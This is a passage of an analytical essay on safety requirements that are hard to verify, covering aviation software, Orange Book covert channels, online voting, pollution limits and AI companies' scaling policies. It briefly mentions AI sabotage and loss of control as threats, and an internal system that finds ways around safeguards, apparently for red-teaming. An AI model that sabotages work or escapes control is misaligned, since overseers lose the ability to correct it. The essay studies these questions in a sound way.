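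Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that this amounted to demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. By 2011, they were dismayed that people were citing their work to defend the practice, arguing that nobody should ask for an impossible proof. They wanted regulators either to set limits that could be confirmed, at least for a system's early years, or to admit openly that society was accepting an unknown risk. British regulators came close to such an admission over the Airbus A320, which introduced dependence on digital flight controls to airliners in the late 1980s. *Design for Validation* quotes the British authority's head of avionics conceding that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software, which it had nevertheless certified.

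FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules on hidden failures, which can go undetected until a second failure makes them dangerous. The accompanying guidance still accepts a controlled development process where exhaustive testing is impossible. Daniels and Tudor report, however, that European regulators will not rely on the development process alone to prevent a common error from disabling all of an aircraft's flight controls.

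### The fleet's record

Defenders of process-based certification can point to a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also saved many lives by largely ending crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once caused half of all aviation deaths.

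The record can even confirm part of the original goal. The British regulators wanted catastrophic failures of all systems combined to stay below one in 10 million hours. If a type of aircraft flies 30 million hours without a crash caused by software, the rule of 3 ÷ *n* gives 95 percent confidence that its software meets that overall limit. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would reach 30 million hours in ten years. But the regulator has to decide whether to let the aircraft fly long before this evidence exists, and the evidence applies only to software that stays the same.

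In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer attributes the safety record of airliners more to experience than to certification. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for tens of millions of hours, and investigators study every crash. Downer argues that the industry made its aircraft reliable by learning from accidents, and knows they are reliable because it has watched similar ones for decades. If Downer is right, the record of older aircraft can't show that a radically new design is reliable, even if the new design passes the same certification. Rushby agrees that the industry's conservatism and its habit of learning from accidents probably contributed to its success, but he thinks the guidelines themselves are sound.

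It is hard to say when a design is similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch because of software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, and one of its measurements was too large for the old code.

For the 737 MAX, a revision of an aircraft from the 1960s, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Its engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because they assumed that pilots would recognize and correct it within seconds. So neither the limit of one in a billion nor the ban on catastrophic single failures applied. In October 2018, faulty sensor readings set off the software and a 737 MAX crashed. An FAA analysis then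 estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every three years, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019, faulty readings set off the software again and a second aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people within the type's first half a million or so flights.

The software met its specification, so some engineers say that it did not fail. The FAA's current guidance, however, counts a mistake in requirements as an error, just like a mistake in code. The crashes support Downer's view that certification alone cannot show that a new feature is safe. They also show a weakness in relying on slow change, since a small revision to a familiar aircraft was enough to cause them.

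A milder case followed in late 2025, after an A320 suddenly lost altitude and several passengers were hurt. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data and called for changes to about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only an earlier version of the software.

### Hidden leaks and the Orange Book

All of these calculations assume that dangerous inputs occur by chance. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that its safety analysis must consider. An error triggered by one input in a trillion trillion hardly matters on an ordinary flight, but someone who knows about it can trigger it every time. When a requirement has to hold against an attacker, a long record without failures may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough to cause one.

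The US military faced this problem in the 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It required that no secret information ever reach anyone not cleared to see it. Programmers could enforce this rule for files by stopping users from reading above their clearance and stopping programs that handled secrets from writing to less secret files. But programs that share a machine also affect each other indirectly. A hostile program with access to secrets could keep the processor busy for a moment to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero. A program without clearance could read the message by measuring how fast it ran.

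Engineers call such a leak a covert channel. Removing every one would have left programs sharing almost nothing, which would have defeated the purpose of sharing a computer.

The Defense Department published its criteria for secure computers in 1983 and revised them in 1985. People called them the Orange Book after the color of the cover. They defined seven classes of security, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top, and required developers in the upper classes to search for covert channels and estimate how fast each could carry information. For these channels, the book replaced the ban with guidelines on speed:

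- A channel faster than 100 bits per second was too fast, since that was about the speed of many computer terminals of the time.
- A channel slower than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the system was to be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds.

This relaxed the requirement by changing its form, much as the FDA did when it replaced "no residue" in meat with a level of risk. An engineer can measure the speed of a known channel, unlike a rate of software failures, but no test can confirm that every channel has been found.

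The limits also protected long documents better than short secrets. At 1 bit per second, a channel carries about 10,800 characters a day, or five typed pages, so a spy would need months to copy a long report. But the standard American encryption key of the time was 56 bits long, and the same channel could leak it in less than a minute. Anyone with the key could then read everything it protected.

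### DEC's canceled operating system

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, began work in 1981 on a system that would meet the top class, A1. It let several operating systems run on one of DEC's VAX computers while keeping their data separate. Its developers wrote a formal model of its security. To disrupt covert channels that depend on timing, they slightly randomized the clocks that programs could see, so that a receiving program could not measure delays precisely.

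By the end of 1989, customers were trying the system out. DEC canceled it early in 1990, before the government had finished evaluating it.

People who worked on the project have given mainly commercial reasons. Too few customers were ready to buy it, and export controls limited sales abroad. Customers had also moved toward networks of smaller computers while DEC was building a secure way to share a large one. The government had helped create the demand for secure systems but did little to sustain it. A 1987 policy set only class C2, four classes below A1, as the target for most federal systems that handled sensitive information.

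The requirement could be met. Honeywell had already earned an A1 rating for a smaller system, SCOMP, and DEC's system did not fail its evaluation. But meeting the requirement slowed the project, because every new feature had to go through the same careful design and analysis, and the delay contributed to the lack of buyers. The Bethe-Tait accident also hurt Kalkar through delay. The difference is that DEC's customers could choose a less secure computer, and most of them did.

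### The Pentagon's online voting trial

American soldiers and other citizens abroad often receive their ballots too late to return them by mail. In the early 2000s, Congress told the Pentagon to try electronic voting for them, and the Pentagon built the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) at a cost of about $22 million. Voters in 50 counties across seven states were to use it in the 2004 elections, from any Windows computer with an internet connection. The Pentagon expected up to 100,000 votes.

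It also asked ten outside experts to review the system's security. In January 2004 four of them, David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published a report that urged the Pentagon to stop at once. They had little criticism of the developers and attributed the problem to the internet and personal computers, which the developers could not change. Malicious software on a voter's computer could alter a vote before the voting system received it, while the screen still showed the voter's original choice. They saw no way to fix this without an unforeseen breakthrough.

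The project aimed only to be as secure as voting by mail, which is not secure either. The reviewers answered that a thief has to steal paper ballots one batch at a time, while one person anywhere in the world might change thousands of electronic votes without leaving a trace. A 2004 trial in which nobody noticed an attack would have proved little about security, and it might have led officials to expand the system to a larger election that was more worth attacking.

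The other six experts did not sign the report. One of them, Ted Selker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it reflected the professional paranoia of security researchers. But within two weeks Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, decided not to use SERVE because the Pentagon could not assure the legitimacy of the votes. Congress let the Pentagon postpone the experiment, then passed a law in 2014 that dropped the instruction to hold one.

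SERVE ended because nobody could demonstrate its safety, even though the money was already spent, the developers were nearly finished, and Congress had asked for the trial. No statute specified how secure the votes had to be, so the Pentagon applied its own standard.

### Countries that accept online voting

Other governments have considered the same weakness and adopted online voting anyway. Estonia has let all its voters vote online since 2005, and Estonians cast just over half of their votes online in the 2023 parliamentary election. The country used online voting again in the October 2025 local elections. Voters identify themselves with a government identity card or a phone, and they can vote again if someone pressured them the first time.

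Estonia does not claim that voters' computers are free of malicious software. Instead, a voter can use a second device, soon after voting, to check which choice the election server received. This turns a requirement to prevent tampering into one to detect it. Suppose one voter in 20 checks, and malicious software changes votes at random. The chance that nobody who checks has a changed vote is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent for 10 changed votes
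0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent for 100

A large attack would therefore almost certainly affect at least one voter who checks. But an attacker who can guess which voters never check would target them, and one who also controls the second device could hide the change. The calculation is therefore much more reassuring about random errors than about a capable attacker. Even when voters notice a change and complain, officials must believe them and decide what to do about an election that has already taken place.

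Switzerland relaxed the requirement by limiting the share of the electorate to whom its cantons may offer online voting, so that a failure is less likely to decide a national vote. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt suspended its trial after it could not decrypt about 2,000 online votes in a national referendum, a failure that involved no attacker. The Australian state of New South Wales stopped using its online voting system after the system broke down during local elections in December 2021 and a court ordered three of the contests to be rerun.

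Many towns in Ontario, Canada, let residents vote online in local elections, and France offers online voting to citizens abroad in some elections. In the United States, about 30 states let some voters, mostly soldiers and citizens overseas, return ballots by email, fax or a website. In 2020 four federal agencies rated this a high risk even with safeguards. The states accepted the risk because some of those voters would otherwise not vote at all. SERVE was meant for the same group and would have protected their ballots better than ordinary email does.

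In January 2026 a group of computer scientists who study elections repeated that no known technology makes internet voting secure enough for public elections. Supporters of Estonia's online voting can reply that in 20 years nobody has shown that an election there was stolen online. That is some evidence about the attackers Estonia has faced so far, but a successful attack of the kind the SERVE reviewers described might leave no trace.

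## Pollution limits called impossible and then met

Anyone with the right instrument can measure car exhaust or the air in a factory, whereas no test could confirm that airline software met its limit. In the 1970s, American carmakers and plastics companies told regulators that they could not meet new pollution limits, but they later met most of them. The government had set the limits beyond what existing equipment could do so that companies would develop better equipment. Such rules are called technology-forcing.

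### Car exhaust

Before 1970, federal law required carmakers to use only pollution controls that were already feasible, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American manufacturers for conspiring to delay such controls, and they settled. At the end of 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same percentage by 1976.

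Congress also allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if the delay was essential to the public interest. Manufacturers had to have tried in good faith to meet the limits and had to show that effective technology was not available. The EPA could not grant the delay if a National Academy of Sciences study had found that the technology was available.

Five manufacturers applied for the delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to comply. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, nevertheless refused the delay in May, because his staff predicted that the companies could comply. The staff used a simple formula:

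emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the factor. A car that emitted 0.35 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would meet the 0.41-gram limit under the EPA's average factor for Fords, 0.80, which gives 0.28 grams. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5, which gives 0.88 grams, more than twice the limit. The EPA's factor, being below 1, implied that pollution controls would work better as they aged, and the agency did not explain why. For General Motors, the agency took a car with no catalyst and calculated how it would perform with one, using data mostly from Fords.

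### Who had to prove feasibility

Four of the companies appealed. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof between the companies and the EPA. The companies first had to produce test data showing that they could not comply, which they had done. The EPA then had to show that the method behind its prediction that they could comply was reliable. The agency could count on improvements during the two years before production, but it could not rely on "crystal ball" guesswork.

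The court decided how much proof to demand by comparing the harm from wrongly refusing a delay with the harm from wrongly granting one. If the EPA wrongly refused, car factories might have to stop, although the judges thought the government would never let that happen and would more likely relax the limits at the last moment. This would hurt the company that had done most to comply, which seemed to be Ford, because the cleaner cars were expected to drive worse and cost more. If the EPA wrongly granted a delay, the air would be only slightly dirtier for a while, because 1974 models already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. The court concluded that a wrong refusal would be worse and sent the case back to the EPA.

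This reasoning is sound for a one-year delay, but a series of such delays can do much more harm than any one alone. The ruling also relied on tests run by companies that wanted the delay and had little reason to look for good results. The good-faith requirement was supposed to prevent this, but Ruckelshaus had not yet ruled on it.

### The catalytic converter

The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a metal can in the exhaust system that holds pellets or a honeycomb coated with a metal such as platinum. As hot exhaust flows over the coating, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in gasoline ruins the coating, so the EPA required gas stations to make unleaded fuel generally available by July 1974.

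Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973. His ruling, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), records that every manufacturer still said catalysts were not ready. But by then General Motors had run six cars for 50,000 miles, after which three met the 1975 limits and two almost did. Ruckelshaus found that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass the government's tests.

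The argument therefore shifted to mass production. The industry would need about ten million catalysts in the first year, and General Motors warned of serious unforeseen problems on its production lines. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it, but a manufacturer of catalyst containers gave the same warning even more strongly. Because a delay would lose the manufacturer sales, its warning was much better evidence than the carmakers' own forecasts.

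On April 11, 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay and set interim limits. The limits for California, which had about a tenth of the market, were strict enough to require catalysts on all new passenger cars. He expected most models in the rest of the country to comply without catalysts. He estimated that a 1975 car's control system would cost about $160 more than a 1973 car's, including $57 for the catalyst.

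The manufacturers went further than required and put catalysts on most of the cars they sold nationwide in 1975. The feared shutdowns did not happen. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), manufacturers introduced a "three-way" catalyst in 1981 that also controlled nitrogen oxides.

Further delays followed, however. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, trace the original limits and later changes:

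| Pollutant | Car without controls (grams per mile) | Original limit | Original deadline | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the government relaxed the deadline but kept the target. For nitrogen oxides, Congress also raised the target to 1.0 gram per mile in 1977. A 1990 law then required a 60 percent cut, which brought the limit back to the original target of 0.4 grams 18 years late.

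The manufacturers were wrong if they meant that gasoline cars could never be this clean. They may have been right that they could not make a full range of such cars by 1975, but nobody found out, because the limits were relaxed first. Because of the delay, a new car could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile until 1980, almost four times the original limit.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported the deaths of several workers, which doctors linked to angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. An Italian researcher had found the same cancer in rats that breathed the gas at 250 parts per million, half the American workplace limit at the time.

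In October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours. The companies said this was not feasible, and OSHA's own consultant agreed, estimating the cost at about $1 billion. Industry representatives argued that the rule threatened most of the plants. A study for the industry estimated that about two million jobs could disappear if PVC production stopped, but this estimate was not evidence that production would stop.

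The companies sued. They argued that OSHA had no evidence they could reach the limit, and that their workers would have to wear respirators all the time. In January 1975 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the rule. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* says that the judges stressed the danger to the 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply. The judges in the exhaust case had demanded far more evidence that the standard could be met. The difference is defensible, because delaying the car standard by a year would have made the air only slightly worse, while the same delay for vinyl chloride would have left workers breathing a gas known to cause fatal cancer.

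The industry complied fully within about 18 months, although the rule had allowed seven years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, puts the cost at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Companies sealed leaks, improved ventilation, changed their reactors and automated some of the work. Within a year of the rule, one company was selling a new "stripping" process that improved production of the plastic and reduced workers' exposure. The industry lost a little production capacity.

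Plastics companies met a 500-fold cut in permitted exposure in much less time than carmakers needed to meet a tenfold cut in emissions. The number of machines probably explains much of the difference. Engineers could adjust each plastics plant until it complied, and trained staff then ran it. A carmaker had to build millions of converters that would keep working for years, even if owners neglected them.

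### Forecasts and outcomes for eight rules

The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with outcomes for eight OSHA rules, in some cases looking at only one of the affected industries. For five of them, it could compare forecast and actual spending on compliance:

| Rule and industry | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | about $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
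| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | somewhat more than forecast |
| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | at most $20 million by 1994 |

The cost forecasts for cotton dust and formaldehyde were too high mainly because OSHA assumed that companies would add ventilation and enclose their machines. It preferred familiar methods because it had to defend its forecasts in court. Textile companies instead replaced old machinery, which they also needed to do to compete with foreign mills, and most foundries switched to resins with less formaldehyde. Hospitals spent more than forecast partly because many chose to go well below the legal limit, fearing health risks and lawsuits.

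The smelters, however, spent little because they did not install most of the equipment they needed to meet the limit.

The other three rules dealt with accidents. The industry forecast that a rule on dust explosions would close grain elevators, but few if any closed because of it. The study could not measure what that rule cost. A rule on equipment for cleaning tall buildings saved less than expected because construction slumped. OSHA allowed a new way of controlling power presses, but almost no factory adopted it. The rule required an outside organization to certify each press, and the risk of lawsuits deterred anyone from doing so.

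### What made the limits achievable

Engineers already knew a physical way to meet the limits on car exhaust and vinyl chloride. They had to make a known chemical reaction last longer for exhaust, and stop a gas from escaping for vinyl chloride. Inspectors could measure compliance within hours or days, so companies quickly learned whether a change had worked. By contrast, nobody could measure whether a reactor would melt down less than once in a million years.

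Large markets gave suppliers a reason to invest. A company that made a good catalyst could hope to sell millions a year, and the inventors of the new PVC processes earned money by licensing them. The companies also knew what limit they had to meet, whereas the 1973 ban set no noise limit for anyone who wanted to build a quiet supersonic airliner.

The deadlines were credible, although this is less obvious for cars because the government kept postponing them. By 1977, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, industry had missed standards under the 1970 law and court disputes had severely hampered enforcement. But each delay for carmakers came with interim limits that new cars had to meet to be sold, so companies could not simply wait for Congress to give up. The 1975 limits cut permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half from the year before.

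### The rules that failed

One objection is that people retell these stories because they ended well. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), which collects industry predictions that proved wrong, mentions cotton dust and vinyl chloride but not lead in its summary of the congressional study. The study used published histories where it could, and two of its cases were already famous. According to the study, its sample included more than its share of rules that people expected to be expensive or difficult. This only partly answers the objection, because OSHA had judged all eight rules feasible and issued them, so the sample could not include a limit that the agency had dropped as hopeless.

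Some limits really were infeasible. OSHA considered a cotton dust limit twice as strict for the dustiest operations but rejected it because it judged that most plants could not meet it. Researchers who revisited the question a few years later found no new technology that would have made the limit widely achievable.

The clearest failure was the limit on lead in workplace air, which OSHA cut in 1978 from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50. Smelters that recycled old batteries had five years to comply. Good evidence showed that most could reach 100 with ordinary equipment, but OSHA was counting partly on new smelting processes to get them to 50. The only American smelter that used one of these processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another of the processes was still undeveloped in the mid-1990s. By 1994 most plants had not met even the old limit of 200.

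The smelters might have done better in other circumstances. The price of lead fell sharply after 1979, the EPA imposed expensive rules of its own at the same time, and OSHA tolerated slow progress. Companies did not meet the requirement OSHA wrote, but workers still benefited. Respirators, protective clothing and better washing facilities helped to lower the lead in their blood, as did falling levels of lead in the environment.

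Carmakers also missed a deadline for technology that already worked. In 1970 the government gave them until July 1973 to protect people in the front seats of new cars without relying on seat belts, and another year to protect everyone else. Regulators had airbags in mind, and the industry had a working system by 1973. But the government repeatedly postponed the rule and then withdrew it in 1981. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal in 1983.

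The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to the credibility of the two agencies. The auto safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA needed Congress to approve any long delay, so carmakers had more to gain by resisting the safety agency. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects how complex the technologies were and how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers to develop them. Credibility and complexity could both have mattered, but complexity alone cannot explain why the government withdrew a rule that companies already knew how to meet. Airbags were not required in all new American cars until September 1997, 24 years after the first deadline.

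## How the cases are used in the argument over AI

Both sides of the argument over AI draw on the history of nuclear power. Some writers conclude that a dangerous technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe, while others conclude that too much caution can do more harm than accidents. AI companies have also written safety requirements for themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped some of its own requirements that it said might be impossible to meet.

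### Proof before use

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear reactors. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons that the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be one in 100 million to one in a billion, which makes AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

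These figures imply that AI now carries a risk of about one in 1,000 per year. The same interview attributes an estimate of 10 percent to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be one in 200 per year.

Russell's nuclear figure is far stricter than actual practice. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives his figure as one in a million, which is looser but still 100 times stricter than the NRC staff's benchmark of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have had about one major accident per 7,000 reactor-years. Russell could start from a looser limit and still want extinction to be much rarer than a meltdown. But the nuclear precedent is weaker than he suggests, because regulators licensed reactors without anyone having confirmed that they met even the looser limit.

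Russell wants the developer to prove that the risk of losing control of an AI system is below a set threshold. Nobody could confirm a limit of one in 100 million per year by observation. To get around this, he proposes in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that engineers build systems that are "safe by construction" and would need no testing. He says the field must become more like aviation and nuclear power, but both industries test heavily, and aviation also learns from crashes.

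Russell also told NDTV that the head of one AI company thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Chernobyl had a similar effect on the state that licensed the Kalkar reactor.

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently, draws a narrower conclusion. In a 2019 paper on the systems that control nuclear weapons, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), she argues for excluding "unassurable technologies like AI" from those systems. This would restrict where the military uses AI without stopping AI development.

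Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop people from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Their main claim is that people would by default lose control of such a system (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they believe this because no one knows how to make an advanced AI's actions match human interests.

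*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem with space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch, and with reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react. It also cites leaded gasoline and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. The Guardian's 2025 review of the book counters that history is full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as the population collapse that Malthus predicted and the Y2K computer bug. Neither list shows how often such warnings are right, because each side chose its examples. Y2K is a doubtful example, since programmers fixed many of the faulty systems in time.

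### Nuclear regulation as a warning

The investor Marc Andreessen uses the nuclear case to argue the opposite. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) blames the precautionary principle for holding back civilian nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He also argues that slowing AI will cause deaths. Strict rules did delay some reactors, including the one at Kalkar, which was held up for years over one hypothetical accident. But American utilities also faced a slump in demand for electricity, so the rules alone cannot explain how few reactors they built.

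Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose drastic restrictions. But their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) relies mainly on the slow spread of earlier inventions such as electricity, not on reactors that regulators stopped.

Others want to copy nuclear regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* reports that some people consider his licensing proposal anti-competitive. It also describes the duty of nuclear operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Such a duty can hardly be impossible to meet, because it takes account of what is feasible, but it sets no maximum risk.

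AI has become a reason to relax nuclear rules. Guerra and Khlaaf criticize officials for using a supposed AI arms race to justify the 2025 order to overhaul the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, they expect this to skew cost-benefit analysis and expose the public to more radiation.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The policy did not define the safeguards for the most capable models, which Anthropic compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

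Anthropic had begun to loosen its safety policy by 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the month it first used its third level of safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, because it said the dangers at that level did not warrant such protection. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

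Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the new structure.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Pause training or delay release | Must delay only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals can make strong safety cases |
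| State-backed hackers could steal a model | Higher levels would require protection | Protection is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, but would admit the danger and press for regulation | Anthropic follows its own plan, which is less demanding than its advice to the industry |
| The public wants evidence | Reports on whether the required safeguards are in place | Risk reports every three to six months, and public goals that are not binding |

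Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It relaxed the requirements for future models, mostly by turning conditions into goals or recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company also wrote that the higher safeguards "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

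Its main argument is about competitors. If careful developers pause and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8 percent. If the other four then become more reckless and their risk rises to 2.5 percent each, the chance returns to 9.6 percent. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much its absence would change the other companies' risk, which nobody has measured.

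Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that unreachable requirements distorted Anthropic's judgment. The company would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so its staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its newest model was below one threshold, while conceding that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The FDA came under similar pressure when two dyes faced a ban under the Delaney Clause.

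Karnofsky also says that slowing down to keep risks low might make sense if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. Without that will, he prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. One such goal at Anthropic was to build an internal system that found ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic paid to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

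### What the critics say

The most common complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old commitments, and that dropping them will make future agreements harder. He quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who considered the old policy unworkable but still wanted Anthropic held accountable for abandoning it.

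Defenders point out that the policy always had an escape clause. From 2024, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But the new policy lets Anthropic pass a threshold first, unless it has a clear lead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". In our view the critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise, given how it described the policy in 2023, though whether it should have kept that promise is a separate question.

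In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund object that the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also note that the new reports rely largely on the company's own account, and that other companies may weaken their policies without adding transparency. They nevertheless came to see the revision more favorably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred that it be honest about that.

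On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

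In April 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. The conditions are sensible for a single adjustment, but if several companies each settle for slightly more protection than the least careful one, standards can fall a long way without any company breaking its own rule.

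### How well the comparisons fit

The closest case for failure data is airline software, which no test can show to be reliable enough before it flies. AI developers can collect plenty of data on everyday mistakes but very little on catastrophes. Airlines also fly similar designs for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, so less of an earlier model's record applies to the new one. Engineers can check flight software against a written specification, but Russell says that AI systems are "grown" instead of designed, which leaves much less to check.

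The list of threats in Anthropic's policy resembles the AEC's list of credible accidents. Anthropic's list covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Reactor engineers could at least calculate what would happen if a listed pipe broke, whereas Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. Each company also writes its own list. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, faults OpenAI for no longer treating "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat, a category the AEC's list also lacked.

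No AI company needs anything like the AEC license that Consolidated Edison sought for a reactor in Queens. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the developers write them. The 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions are more like these frameworks, because the Pentagon set the limits for its own weapons and kept many weapons that did not meet them. But Congress could appoint physicists to inspect the weapons program, while Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

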